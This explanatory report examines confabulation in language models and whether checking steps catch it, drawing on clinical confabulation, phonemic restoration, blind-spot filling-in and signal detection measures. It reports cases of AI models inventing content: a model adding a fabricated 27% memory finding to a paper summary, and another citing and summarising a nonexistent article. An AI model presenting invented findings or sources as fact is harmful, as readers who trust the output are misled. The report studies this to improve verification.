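# Generate-then-verify systems and confabulation: when checking removes false content and when it fails

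## What confabulation is and how a generate-then-verify system works

In a generate-then-verify system, a language model produces an answer and a second step checks it before anyone relies on it. The check may involve the same model, another model, a program, a document or a person. People build these systems because language models sometimes invent content when they lack information and state it in the same confident tone as everything else. This is called confabulation or, more commonly, hallucination.

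*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise *Rhyme and reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018). The summary claimed that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops about environmental change with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and interpreted the poems. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in their paper.

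The error was hard to spot because the summary read like an abstract and gave an exact percentage, which looks like something a person has already checked. Illingworth caught it only by knowing the source. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) point out in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* that errors of this kind often look correct to anyone who does not know the subject. Illingworth finds newer models much better and now rarely sees an invented reference. The more common fault is an overclaim, in which the source is real but the summary goes further than the source does.

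### Where the word comes from

Doctors first used "confabulation", from the Latin *fabula* ("story"), for patients with memory disorders who sincerely report things that did not happen. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described such patients more than a century ago, and Korsakoff syndrome, a severe amnesia caused by a lack of thiamine, usually after years of heavy drinking, is still the classic setting. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) describes a 61-year-old man who explained his brother's supposed long absence by saying the brother had moved abroad, although the brother was visiting him every week. The man believed what he said, so he was not lying. StatPearls, a medical reference work, uses the phrase "honest lying" for this.

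A listener usually cannot tell a confabulation from a true memory. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, compare two patients' answers to a doctor who asked how their illness began. One described a sore throat, days off school and a mother who called the doctor. The other described a violent headache, vomiting and eyes that would not stay open. Both stories are plausible, and the first can be recognized as a confabulation only because we know from outside the story that the patient was 67.

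Clinicians disagree about what causes confabulation. StatPearls offers the hypothesis that patients are filling gaps in their memory. Dalla Barba and La Corte find that in most confabulations, the patient mistakes a real habit or routine for a particular event, and that fewer than 5% are bizarre. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, attributes confabulation to a failed check, so his account is the closest of the three to a generator with a broken checker. In his theory, a region at the base of the frontal lobes signals within about 300 milliseconds that a memory does not belong to the present, and patients with damage there act on old memories as if they were current.

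A confabulated claim can be true. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define confabulation as an ill-grounded claim, because a person with no access to the evidence may still be right by accident. So may a model that guesses an obscure date. In this report, confabulation therefore means false or unsupported content that fills a gap in knowledge and comes across as if it were known.

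### Why some authors avoid "hallucination"

A hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. A text model has no senses, so Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that the word misdescribes what happens, because the model is making something up rather than seeing something that is absent. They concede that "confabulation" is less vivid and less widely understood. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree but make an exception for speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turn sound into text. "Hallucination" fits rather better when Whisper outputs words that nobody spoke. The US standards institute, NIST, also chose "confabulation", and its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists it among twelve risks of generative AI.

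The term "confabulation" comes from psychiatry and can mislead when applied to models. De Boer and colleagues limit the comparison to behaviour: patients and models both fill gaps with coherent material, but a model has no autobiographical memory to lose.

Researchers who accept the term "confabulation" also define it differently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use nearly the opposite definition. They count an error as a confabulation only if the model stays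 wrong, and never expresses uncertainty, under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion" because a second run can produce the right answer. Although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, confabulation rates based on the two definitions are not comparable.

Both papers exclude cases that matter for checking. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model learned from false training data, because the model repeats them consistently. Kim and colleagues exclude "I don't know" answers, which give the reader a warning that a confident error does not. They surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. Of these, 23 wanted "I don't know" answers kept separate from confident errors, but only four had separated them in their own work.

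### How fluent text comes to be false

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit a large body of writing.

No step in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true. After the words "poetry boosts memory by", a percentage is a likely continuation whether or not anyone has measured one. For a famous fact, a single answer usually gets most of the probability. For an obscure one, the probability may be spread over several answers of the same form, but the software still picks one, and the sentence is just as grammatical. NIST therefore calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", and notes that the same next-word prediction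 also produces accurate text.

### The loop

A generate-then-verify system checks an answer after generating it. Given a question or a request, such as one for a summary, the generator proposes a candidate answer. If the candidate is long, designers often split it into single claims, because one invented figure can appear among nine accurate statements. The checker then examines the candidate and returns a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a score or a written criticism.

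A rule turns the verdict into one of four actions. The system can accept the candidate, or it can abstain and give no answer. It can reject the candidate and have the generator start again, which may produce a clean summary or a different invented number. It can also send the criticism back for revision, so that the generator changes the faulty claim and keeps the rest. A revised candidate must also be checked, because the correction is new text from the same generator.

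Farquhar and colleagues built a system with resampling as the check and abstention as the action. The model answers the same question ten times. A second program sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The system then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers scatter:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 1, and ten different meanings give about 3.3. Above a chosen threshold the system declines to answer.

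When a model was asked which country has fado as its national music, it named Portugal every time in almost the same words, and the entropy was low. When it was asked what the protein STARD10 does, it gave a different function in each run. The method also raises false alarms. When the question was about the launch of a British satellite service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year, and the grouping program treated these as a disagreement. A more serious limit is that the method misses mistakes the model repeats every time, because the answers don't vary.

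### Who does the checking

Checkers differ in what they have to go on. The table applies each kind to the invented 27%.

| Checker | What it has to go on | Applied to the 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | Its memory and the whole conversation that led to the candidate | Ask Claude in the same chat where the figure comes from |
| Same model, fresh context | Its memory, the question and the candidate | Paste the summary into a new chat and ask whether it is right |
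| Another model | A different memory, the question and the candidate | Give the summary to another company's model |
| Outside evidence | Information that neither generator nor checker produced | Open the paper and look for the figure |

The kinds can be combined, since a model in a fresh context can also receive the paper. Without such evidence, a request for proof may produce more made-up content. Berberette and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, to describe animals that feed on dead matter and then to cite a source. The model cited an article that does not exist and summarized it. One old model proves little about current ones, but Illingworth, whose standard prompt asks for a source and an exact quotation behind every claim, still warns that a tool can make up both. The reader therefore has to open the cited source to check it.

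Patients do something similar under questioning. Bortolotti describes Henry, who had memory impairments after frontal brain damage and said he had been married for four months, when he had been married for 30 years. When someone asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted. The question exposed a contradiction but gave him no access to the missing memory, and without it he explained the contradiction with another false claim.

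### Perception as guess and correction

Pairing a guess with a check is an old idea in the study of perception. In the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing and hearing rest on "unconscious inference." He argued that the senses supply too little information to determine what is out there, so the mind draws a conclusion from past experience without noticing. Around 1960, Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a version for speech called analysis by synthesis. In their model, the listener internally generates a candidate pattern, compares it with the incoming sound, and tries others until the mismatch is small.

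In predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard set out for vision in 1999, higher brain areas continuously send predictions down, lower areas send back the part that the prediction missed, and the higher areas adjust. In *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, Gershman (2019) thinks that inference alone doesn't explain which content people experience. A person in a wallpapered bathroom is sure that the pattern continues behind their head but doesn't experience seeing it there, while the edge of their visual field looks richly detailed even though it is blurred. Gershman suggests that a second mechanism, a discriminator, classifies internal content as real or not, and that people experience the content it classifies as real. Gershman calls the discussion "rampantly speculative", and the proposal is about brains, so it isn't evidence about language models.

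A listener can compare a guess with the sound. Even in phonemic restoration, where a noise replaces a missing speech sound, the listener still hears the rest of the sentence. A language model answering from memory has only its memory to draw on, and if it then checks its answer, it relies on the same stored patterns. A model given the relevant document is closer to the listener's position, as is a speech recogniser. Studies of perception can therefore suggest where a check might fail in a language model, but only tests on language models can show whether it does.

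### How to measure a checker

Suppose a café worker sniffs 200 open cartons of milk, of which 100 are good and 100 are sour, and accepts 90 of the good ones and 20 of the sour ones. The true acceptance rate, the share of good cartons accepted, is 90%. The false acceptance rate, the share of sour cartons accepted, is 20%. The same two rates describe a checker of answers, with right candidates in place of good cartons and wrong candidates in place of sour ones.

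Now the owner complains about waste, and the worker becomes more lenient, accepting 97 good cartons and 42 sour ones. The worker's nose is no worse. What has moved is the response bias, the leaning towards one answer when the evidence does not decide. If the worker catches a cold and accepts 70 good cartons and 60 sour ones, the nose really has got worse, and discriminability has fallen. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, measures discriminability as

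d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The worker scores about 2.1 both before and after the complaint, and about 0.3 with the cold. A worker who pours from every carton has a perfect true acceptance rate and no discriminability at all.

Farquhar and colleagues report a related measure, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and 2023 models, compared with about 0.70 for a method that uses the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, 0.79 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, roughly half that of the healthy café worker.

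Schnider's test for confabulating patients also relies on counting false acceptances. Patients watch a long series of pictures and report when one repeats. In the first run, a feeling of familiarity is enough to recognize a repeat. The second run uses the same pictures, so all of them feel familiar, and patients have to sense whether a picture has already appeared in that run. Healthy people and other amnesic patients maintain their performance. Confabulating patients accept more and more pictures that they have not yet seen in the current run. In individual patients, recovering the ability to make this distinction predicted the end of the confabulations. Any such test must count correct recognitions as well as false ones, because a patient who had only become more willing to answer yes would produce more of both.

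## How listeners restore missing speech sounds and why they cannot catch themselves doing it

Coughs and other noises often drown out bits of speech, but listeners can usually still follow what is said. They infer the missing sound from the rest of the sentence and hear it as if it had been there. This effect, called phonemic restoration, is useful for studying checks because the experimenter knows exactly which sound is missing and can test whether the listener knows too.

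### The missing "s" in "legislatures"

Warren (1970), in *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*, took a recording of the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city" and replaced 120 milliseconds of it with a cough of the same length. The cut removed the first "s" in "legislatures" and the edges of the neighbouring sounds, which can reveal the missing "s". Twenty psychology students heard the result through headphones. After listening, they got a typed copy of the sentence, circled the place where the cough had come, and said whether it had completely replaced the circled sounds.

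Nineteen of the 20 students said no sound was missing, and the other picked the wrong sound as the missing one. None of them put the cough in the right place. Half put it outside the word, and the median error was five speech sounds. A second group of 20 heard a tone instead of a cough, and all of them said the sentence was complete. Staff and graduate students who knew the "s" had been cut still heard it as distinctly as the sounds around it.

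When several sounds would fit, the sentence determines which one people hear. Warren describes an experiment by Gary Sherman in which a cough came just before "ite", which could end "kite", "bite" or "fight". In a sentence about snarling dogs, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight". *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* (2022) gives a similar example, in which noise followed by "ask" can be heard as "mask" or "task", depending on what the listener expects.

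Warren and Sherman (1974), in *Phonemic restorations based on subsequent context*, ruled out the possibility that listeners were hearing some trace of the missing sound left in the recording. They had the speaker say the wrong sound: "delibery" for "delivery" in a sentence about a new colour TV, and "deliveration" for "deliberation" in one about an indecisive jury. They then cut out the wrong sound and put noise in its place. Listeners heard the correct words, as the sentences required, and nobody reported the sound the speaker had made.

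### Nine groups, four hearings

A year after the first demonstration, Warren and Obusek (1971), in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, tested whether listeners could catch the restoration if they had more chances. They divided 180 students into nine groups of 20. Each group heard one version of the "legislatures" sentence four times and marked a fresh answer sheet after each hearing. During the fourth hearing, the students had the printed sentence in front of them.

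The table shows how many of the 20 listeners in each group thought no speech sound was missing. The last column gives the median distance between their first answer and the true place, counting each speech sound and each space between words as one position.

| What the listeners heard | "Nothing missing", first hearing | "Nothing missing", fourth hearing | First location error |
|---|---|---|---|
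| Cough in place of "s" | 19 | 19 | 5.5 |
| Loud tone in place of "s" | 20 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Loud buzz in place of "s" | 15 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Soft tone in place of "s" | 18 | 14 | 4.5 |
| Soft buzz in place of "s" | 18 | 17 | 4.2 |
| Cough in place of "gis" | 18 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Silent gap in place of "s" | 13 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Click on top of an intact "s" | 20 | 20 | 6.4 |

The ninth group also heard the cough, but the experimenters told these listeners beforehand that it had replaced part of the sentence. They only had to find where the cough occurred, and none of the 20 succeeded.

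In the other groups, listeners had to give the right place and recognise that a sound was missing there for an answer to count as fully correct. The silent-gap group gave 24 such answers out of 80, while the seven groups that heard a cough, tone or buzz in place of speech gave one out of 560. Thirteen of the 20 listeners in the silent-gap group missed the silence the first time, but most of them noticed it after hearing the sentence again.

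Hearing the sentence again did not help the noise groups in this way. Their guesses about the place got closer, with the median error in the cough group falling from 5.5 positions to about three, but they did not get better at detecting the missing sound. In the soft-tone group, the number who suspected that something was missing rose from two to six, but the seven noise groups together still produced only that one correct answer.

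Part of the contrast comes from strict scoring. Warren and Sherman played seven sentences three times each and counted a location as correct if the listener circled no more than three sounds, including the missing one. Out of 420 answers per group, 118 were correct with noise, 108 with noise and a warning that a sound was missing, and 182 with a silent gap. The warning again made no difference. This time a second hearing helped, even in the noise groups. Correct locations across the three groups rose from 99 on the first hearing to 150 on the second and 159 on the third. But when listeners also had to recognise that a sound was missing, repetition made no significant difference with either noise or silence.

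A second hearing can help people find the noise, but the only evidence that it helps them notice a missing sound comes from the silent gap in "legislatures".

Listeners find it harder to detect a gap in speech when noise fills it than when it is silent. Warren and Obusek compare the spoken sentence to a printed page, where a reader can spot an erased letter. If reading worked like hearing, a letter covered by an ink blot would still look perfectly clear, and the blot would look like a transparent smear over some other part of the text. Their explanation is that listeners have learned to discount a cough because it normally comes from somewhere else in the room, but they need to notice a silence because it normally comes from the speaker and pauses carry meaning.

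### Samuel's test: is the sound under the noise or gone?

Each listener heard only one version of a sentence, so these experiments can't separate perception from guesswork. A listener who really hears the "s" will say that nothing is missing, but so will one who doesn't hear it and assumes that a fluent sentence must be complete.

The psychologist Arthur Samuel solved this problem in *Phonemic Restoration* (1981) by adding a condition in which the speech sound is still present. The procedure has four steps.

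1. Record a word and find one speech sound in it.
2. Make two versions. In the "added" version, noise plays on top of the sound. In the "replaced" version, the same noise plays where the sound used to be.
3. Play one version and ask the listener whether the word is intact under the noise or has a piece missing.
4. Over many trials, count how often the listener answers "intact" to each version.

The counts give the two rates that describe any checker. The share of added versions that the listener calls intact is the true acceptance rate, and the share of replaced versions that the listener calls intact is the false acceptance rate. If the listener restores the missing sound perfectly, the two versions sound the same and d′ falls to zero. If the listener is merely lenient, like the café worker after the owner's complaint, both rates rise together. A common measure of this leaning is

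c = −½ [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

which is zero for a listener with no preference and negative for one who leans towards "intact". For example, a listener who accepts 69% of the added versions and 31% of the replaced ones has a d′ of about 1 and a c of zero. One who accepts 90% and 61% has the same d′, but a c of about −0.8. The second listener lets through nearly twice as many missing sounds with ears that are no worse.

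Listeners told the two versions apart much better when they heard the segments alone than when they heard whole words. The difference between the versions was therefore audible.

This drop could have more than one cause. A whole word gives the listener more to attend to, and its other sounds may partly mask the critical one, whether or not the listener knows the word. Samuel therefore compared words with pseudowords, which are strings of sounds that could be English words but aren't. Both surround the missing piece with speech, but only a real word gives the listener a reason to expect a particular sound. Listeners restored missing pieces better in real words, so they were worse at noticing that those pieces were missing. Samuel was somewhat cautious about this comparison because speakers tend to pronounce pseudowords more slowly, and a longer segment is easier to judge.

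In Samuel's experiment, listeners restored missing sounds even more strongly when they had heard the intact word just before the test. Hearing the word gave them a fresh example to compare with the noisy version, but it also let them know exactly what to expect, and the expectation had the larger effect. For the same reason, a checker who has just seen the expected answer may be a poor judge of whether the evidence for it is there.

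With white noise, a steady hiss, restoration was strong for fricatives such as "s" and stops such as "t", which contain hisses or bursts of noise themselves. It was much weaker for vowels, which have a clear pitch and don't sound like a hiss. Knowledge of the word can't explain this difference, because a listener who knows the word knows its vowels as well as its consonants.

### How a noise can confirm a guess

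Samuel concluded that restoration needs both an expectation and some confirmation from the sound. Listeners who know the word expect a particular speech sound next, and their hearing compares that expectation with what arrives. A hiss is similar enough to an "s" to pass, but silence is not, and a hiss is a poor match for a vowel.

The weakness is easier to see with some probability. Suppose a listener wants to know whether an "s" reached the ear. By Bayes' rule,

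odds after hearing = odds before × P(input | "s" present) / P(input | "s" absent)

If the word makes an "s" 99 times as likely as no "s", the odds start at 99 to 1. Noise loud enough to hide an "s" completely sounds the same whether or not an "s" lies under it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. A silent gap is much less likely with an "s" than without one, because an "s" would have made a sound. If it is one thousandth as likely, the odds drop to about 1 to 10.

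People in these experiments hear the "s". A careful listener would judge an "s" likely but would not count the noise as further evidence for it. In terms of the formula, what people hear seems to depend only on whether an "s" could sound like the input, which is the top half of the fraction. They give too little weight to the bottom half, which is whether the same input would have arrived without an "s". Similarly, people see a pattern continue across the blind spot, where the eye detects no light.

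Outside the laboratory, this habit helps listeners, because when a cough covers the "s" in "legislatures", the speaker almost certainly did say it. Warren and Obusek therefore describe restoration as a practised skill as well as an illusion.

In *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect*, Srinivasan, O'Neill and Patro (2026) played interrupted speech to 25 young adults with normal hearing. The speech switched on and off two or three times a second, so that half of it was missing, and the gaps were either silent or filled with noise. The noise had the same average frequency content as the speech but carried no information about the missing words. Listeners still identified more words when the gaps held noise than when they were silent, in all five sets of speech material.

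The benefit depended on the material. Three sets used fixed sentence patterns and small vocabularies, as in "Ready Charlie go to blue seven now", and filling the gaps accounted for roughly 6% to 18% of the variation in scores. In two sets of open-ended sentences, it accounted for more than half. The fixed patterns left less room for improvement because people scored well even with silent gaps. The best rate of interruption also differed between the two open-ended sets, though this effect was small. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that their sets differ in several ways, including vocabulary, speakers and scoring, so "complexity" refers to all these differences together. They also mention an earlier experiment in a simulated echoing room, where listeners did better with silent gaps than with noise.

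These scores measure how well people guess the missing words, whereas Samuel's d′ measures how well they can tell that something is missing. Noise in the gaps improves people's guesses but also keeps them from noticing that they are guessing. A designer who wants accurate answers and reliable warnings about guesses has to measure the two separately.

### What happens in the brain

Warren's listeners reported what they heard after the sentence had ended, so their reports can't show when the restoration took place. Leonard, Baud and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex*, investigated the timing in five patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain to locate the source of their seizures. They chose pairs of words that differ in one sound, such as "faster" and "factor", and replaced that sound with noise. The patients heard the same noisy recording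 sometimes as one word and sometimes as the other.

This design holds the sound constant, so any difference in brain activity must come from something else. Some electrodes over the auditory cortex, the region that processes sound, recorded different activity for a real "s" and a real "k". During the noise, the activity at these electrodes resembled the response to a real "s" when the patient reported "faster" and the response to a "k" when the patient reported "factor". The effect was strongest about 150 milliseconds after the critical sound began, which is about when the responses to the real sounds differed.

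Leonard and colleagues also used the brain activity to reconstruct the frequencies of the sound. The high-pitched hiss of an "s" appeared in the reconstruction when patients heard the noisy word as "faster", but not when they heard it as "factor". Across all the pairs, the reconstruction of the noisy word correlated at 0.58 with the reconstruction of the word the patient reported, and at 0.37 with that of the other word.

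More surprisingly, the activity differed before the noise arrived. A program could predict the patient's later answer better than chance using activity from before the critical sound. A region in the left frontal lobe contributed more to this prediction on noisy trials than on trials with intact words. Recent experience also affected what patients heard. In about 76% of cases in the single-word task, they heard the noisy version as whichever word of the pair they had heard last.

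The evidence is strong on timing but weaker on cause. Only four word pairs reliably produced both interpretations, and the finding about the left frontal lobe is limited because just two of the five patients had electrodes on the left side. A few times, patients restored the sound even though early activity did little to predict which word they would hear, so the early signal may not be necessary. Patients reported a word or said whether a sentence made sense, but nobody asked them whether a sound was missing. The recordings therefore show how the brain settles on a guess but can't show how well people detect that guess.

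### Does the guess change the evidence?

If knowing a word changes how a listener hears its sounds, the listener checks a guess about the word against evidence that the guess has already altered. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether word knowledge has this effect.

In TRACE, a computer model of speech recognition that James McClelland and Jeffrey Elman published in 1986, knowledge of words changes the record of the sounds themselves. Units that stand for speech sounds activate units that stand for words, and an active word sends activation back down to its own sounds. When noise replaces the "s" in "legislatures", the word therefore activates the missing "s". Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler reject this feedback. They think information flows only upwards, from sounds to words, while a person recognises a word. Knowledge of words can still influence what people report,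 but it does so at a later decision stage and leaves the earlier record of the sounds unchanged.

Norris and Cutler argue against feedback in *More why, less how* (2021). Suppose the sounds so far fit "legislatures" better than any other word. With feedback, the word strengthens its sounds, and these strengthen the word again. But "legislatures" was already the best match, so the loop only increases its lead, in effect counting the same evidence twice. Critics of TRACE also say that a model with feedback risks hallucinating. Given the mispronunciation "phomeme", it might recognize the word as "phoneme" and fail to detect the error.

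Magnuson and colleagues answer this charge in *Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models* (2018). In TRACE, the incoming sound has priority over feedback. "Phomeme" activates the word "phoneme", but less than a correct pronunciation would, so feedback does not erase the mismatch. Supporters of feedback also point to simulations in which TRACE recognises words in noise faster with feedback than without it. They attribute this to words strengthening sounds that fit together while doing little for random noise.

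In *Why might there be lexical-prelexical feedback in speech recognition?*, Norris and McQueen (2025) reply that other changes to TRACE's settings would produce the same speed-up, and that feedback can help TRACE only because TRACE does not make the best use of its input. A model that combines the sounds and the prior odds correctly, as in Bayes' rule, gains nothing from feedback. They do accept a slower kind of feedback, in which knowledge of words helps a listener adjust over time to an unfamiliar way of speaking.

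Simulations can't settle how people restore missing sounds. The best-known behavioural test relies on the way one consonant affects how people hear the next: they tend to hear an ambiguous consonant between "t" and "k" as a "k" after an "s", and as a "t" after a "sh". Experimenters therefore play "Christma–" with a final sound halfway between "s" and "sh", followed by an ambiguous consonant. If knowing the word "Christmas" changes how people hear that consonant, the knowledge must have fed back to an early stage of hearing. McQueen, Jesse and Norris (2009) argued in *No lexical–prelexical feedback during speech perception* that they could explain all the earlier demonstrations without feedback. In *Do They Know It's Christmash?*, Luthra, Crinnion and colleagues (2024) cite newer experiments in which the effect was strong and replicated, which they consider robust support for feedback.

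The brain recordings also partly support feedback. The auditory cortex already responded as if to the restored sound at about 150 milliseconds, which Leonard and colleagues consider inconsistent with the idea that restoration happens only in a decision after perception. The recordings do make that idea unlikely, but they don't show which route the expectation takes. A word the patient heard a moment earlier could have prepared the auditory cortex for one sound over another, in which case no signal would have to travel back from the word during recognition.

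The effects of sentence context complicate both accounts. Samuel found that a sentence that made a word predictable mainly changed response bias, making listeners more willing to call the word intact, whereas knowing the word itself had reduced d′. He therefore proposed that feedback runs from words to their sounds but not from the whole sentence. Leonard and colleagues saw no systematic difference in restoration between single words and words in sentences, but only two patients did the sentence task.

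This does not conflict with the snarling dogs example. A sentence can determine which sound a listener restores without making it harder to tell that a sound is missing. But it can still bias the listener toward answering "intact", so that they accept more missing sounds as well as more intact ones.

### Three predictions for checkers

If the pattern carries over to language models, asking a checker to look again should expose more of the visible gaps, which might be blanks in a table or missing references. Without new evidence, a second look should do little to expose an invented figure in a smooth sentence, which is closer to a speech sound hidden by a cough. An experiment on this also has to include correct answers, because the soft-tone listeners grew more suspicious without finding what was missing, and a checker might do the same.

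Samuel's isolated segments suggest a way to test whether context weakens a check. One can have a checker compare the same claims with the same source, both within the original answer and in isolation, and calculate d′ for each condition. If context weakens the check, d′ should be higher for the isolated claims. Each isolated claim must still make clear which poem or workshop it refers to, or the checker will fail because it lacks that information. The effect of hearing the intact word first is also a reason to test checks that hide the draft from the checker.

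Finally, weak evidence can confirm a strong guess. A document on the right subject may support an invented claim the way the hiss supports the missing "s". It fits the claim, but it would have looked much the same if the claim were false. To test this, an experimenter could pair true and false claims with passages that share their topic but do not settle them, and vary how plausible the false claims are. A checker that tests only whether a passage fits the claim should accept more of the plausible false claims than the implausible ones. A checker that also tests whether the passage would read differently if the claim were false should report that the evidence is inconclusive.

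## Whether people and models can tell a filled-in answer from a known one

A checker with no outside evidence can catch a guess only if something marks it as a guess. Warren and Obusek's listeners had such a mark when the gap in "legislatures" was silent, but not when noise filled it. Vision allows a stricter test because each eye has a region that detects no light, and experimenters can locate that region exactly.

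### Stripes across the blind spot

The optic nerve leaves the eye through a patch that has no light-sensitive cells. This blind spot is 4 to 5 degrees across, about three fingers wide at arm's length. People don't notice it because the visual system fills it in from the surroundings. *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) tested how much people trust what they see there.

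Participants looked at a cross while two round striped patches appeared, one on each side. Some patches had the same stripes all the way through, and others had a small central inset with stripes at right angles to the rest. Participants had to pick the continuous patch. Special glasses sent each patch to one eye only, so the experimenters could place it either over that eye's blind spot or equally far from the cross in a region where the eye sees normally. The inset was about half the size of the blind spot, so a patch centred on the blind spot looked continuous with or without an inset.

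When participants could see an inset in one patch, they chose the other 98.8% of the time. In the decisive trials, one patch lay over the blind spot and one outside it, and both looked continuous. The sensible choice is the patch outside, because participants can see its centre, whereas the blind spot could hide an inset in the other. The 24 participants instead preferred the patch over the blind spot by about 15% (95% interval 8% to 21%), although Ehinger and colleagues had expected them either to prefer the patch outside or to pick at random.

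The blind spot lies in the outer half of each eye's field of view, where vision is somewhat better than in the inner half, but this difference explains at most part of participants' preference for patches shown at the blind spot. In a second group, the preference was 6.6% for patches shown above the blind spot, compared with 12.5% for patches at the blind spot itself. In a third group, it was 13.2% at the blind spot and less than 5% at places just inside and outside it.

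Participants might also have learned during the session that insets never seemed to appear at the blind spot, and chosen accordingly. To test this, the experimenters stopped showing insets at the comparison place above the blind spot, so that participants saw no insets at either place. The preference was still 14.5% at the blind spot, compared with 5.8% above it.

In the most informative control, participants had to choose the patch *with* the inset instead of the continuous one. They preferred the patch outside the blind spot by 7.7%, so they were treating the filled-in pattern as the better example of a continuous one, not just favoring the blind spot. This was a mistake under both instructions, because only the patch over the blind spot could conceal an inset.

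The effect was modest but appeared in every experiment. However, 56 of the 175 recruits failed a screening test with single patches, apparently mostly through inattention, so the results describe careful observers.

Participants could not have favoured the blind spot unless something in the visual system distinguished it from the rest of the field, and the same laboratory had earlier found brain signals that differ between filled-in and seen content. The visual system therefore held some trace of the guess, but that trace biased participants towards the filled-in pattern instead of the real one. Ehinger and colleagues suggest an explanation from predictive coding, which they call "vague and speculative". On this account, the brain predicts the stripes and compares the prediction with the input, but the blind spot sends no input, so no mismatch arises. The filled-in pattern may then seem cleaner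 than a real one, which would mean that the visual system treats a lack of contradiction as support.

### When the gap is in plain view

People can also fill in a gap they can see. In *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026) showed online participants short lines for a fifth of a second. Some lines were complete, some had the middle cut out, and some had a white disc over the middle. In a fourth version, two black discs created the illusion of a line between them.

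In one experiment, 55 participants judged whether the middle of a line was aligned with its ends or turned by 90 degrees. After every two judgements, they said which they trusted more. Some lines were complete, but others had a plain gap, passed behind a disc or were illusory. These three incomplete lines had no visible middle, and accuracy on them was 50%. Participants filled in the middle of the line behind the disc and the illusory line, judging it to be turned only 34% and 18% of the time, compared with 66% for the line with the plain gap. They trusted their judgement of the complete line more in over 90% of comparisons, and trusted the filled-in lines no more than the line with the plain gap.

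The 90% figure is partly due to selection, because Baykan and colleagues kept only participants who favoured the complete line in more than 68% of comparisons. Their tilt experiment gives cleaner evidence. People can judge a line's tilt without its middle, and participants were about equally accurate for complete, cut and covered lines. They were still slightly less confident about the cut and covered ones, and an analysis that included everyone gave similar results.

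Baykan and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence when they know information is missing. If they don't notice the gap, they trust the filled-in content as if they had seen it.

Hearing provides a counterexample to the idea that people treat the blind spot and the covered line differently because the first is a defect of the eye and the second is a fact about the world. *Confidence in auditory perceptual completion* (Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz, 2025) reports an experiment in which a steady tone was interrupted for half a second and the gap was filled with noise. When the noise covered the tone's own frequency, listeners noticed the interruption only 13% of the time. They split almost evenly when asked whether they trusted that judgement more than their judgement of an unbroken tone under the same noise. When the unbroken tone had noise of a different pitch, which left the tone audible,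 they favoured the unbroken tone 60% of the time. The gap was in the world, as with the covered line, but listeners missed it and trusted the filled-in tone nearly as much as a real one, though not more than a real one, as happens at the blind spot. They missed the gap even though the experimenters had played them labelled examples of every kind of tone beforehand.

A second gap in vision gives a result closer to the one for the blind spot. The centre of the retina has no rods, the cells that work in near-darkness, so at night people can't see what they look at directly. In *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, Men and Schütz (2026) showed 18 people striped discs in light that only rods could detect and asked whether the centre of each disc matched its surroundings. They were right 54% of the time when they looked straight at the disc and 92%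 of the time when it was off to one side. Yet when the centre of the side disc did match its surroundings, they trusted their judgement of the central disc more in 62% to 69% of comparisons. Habit may explain some of this, since people see best at the centre of vision in daylight.

Seeing that something blocks the view may not be enough to lower people's confidence either. Baykan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people estimated the number of objects in a partly hidden scene. Participants undercounted the hidden objects but were as confident as when nothing was hidden. They could see the obstacle but did not take into account that whole objects might lie behind it. The awareness hypothesis is a plausible reading of the results, but it also rests on comparing experiments with different tasks and participants, so it still needs a direct test.

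### How people tell the imagined from the seen

Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell whether an experience came from the world or from one's own mind. Mary Cheves West Perky showed in 1910 how it can fail. She asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it, and they thought they were imagining the pictures.

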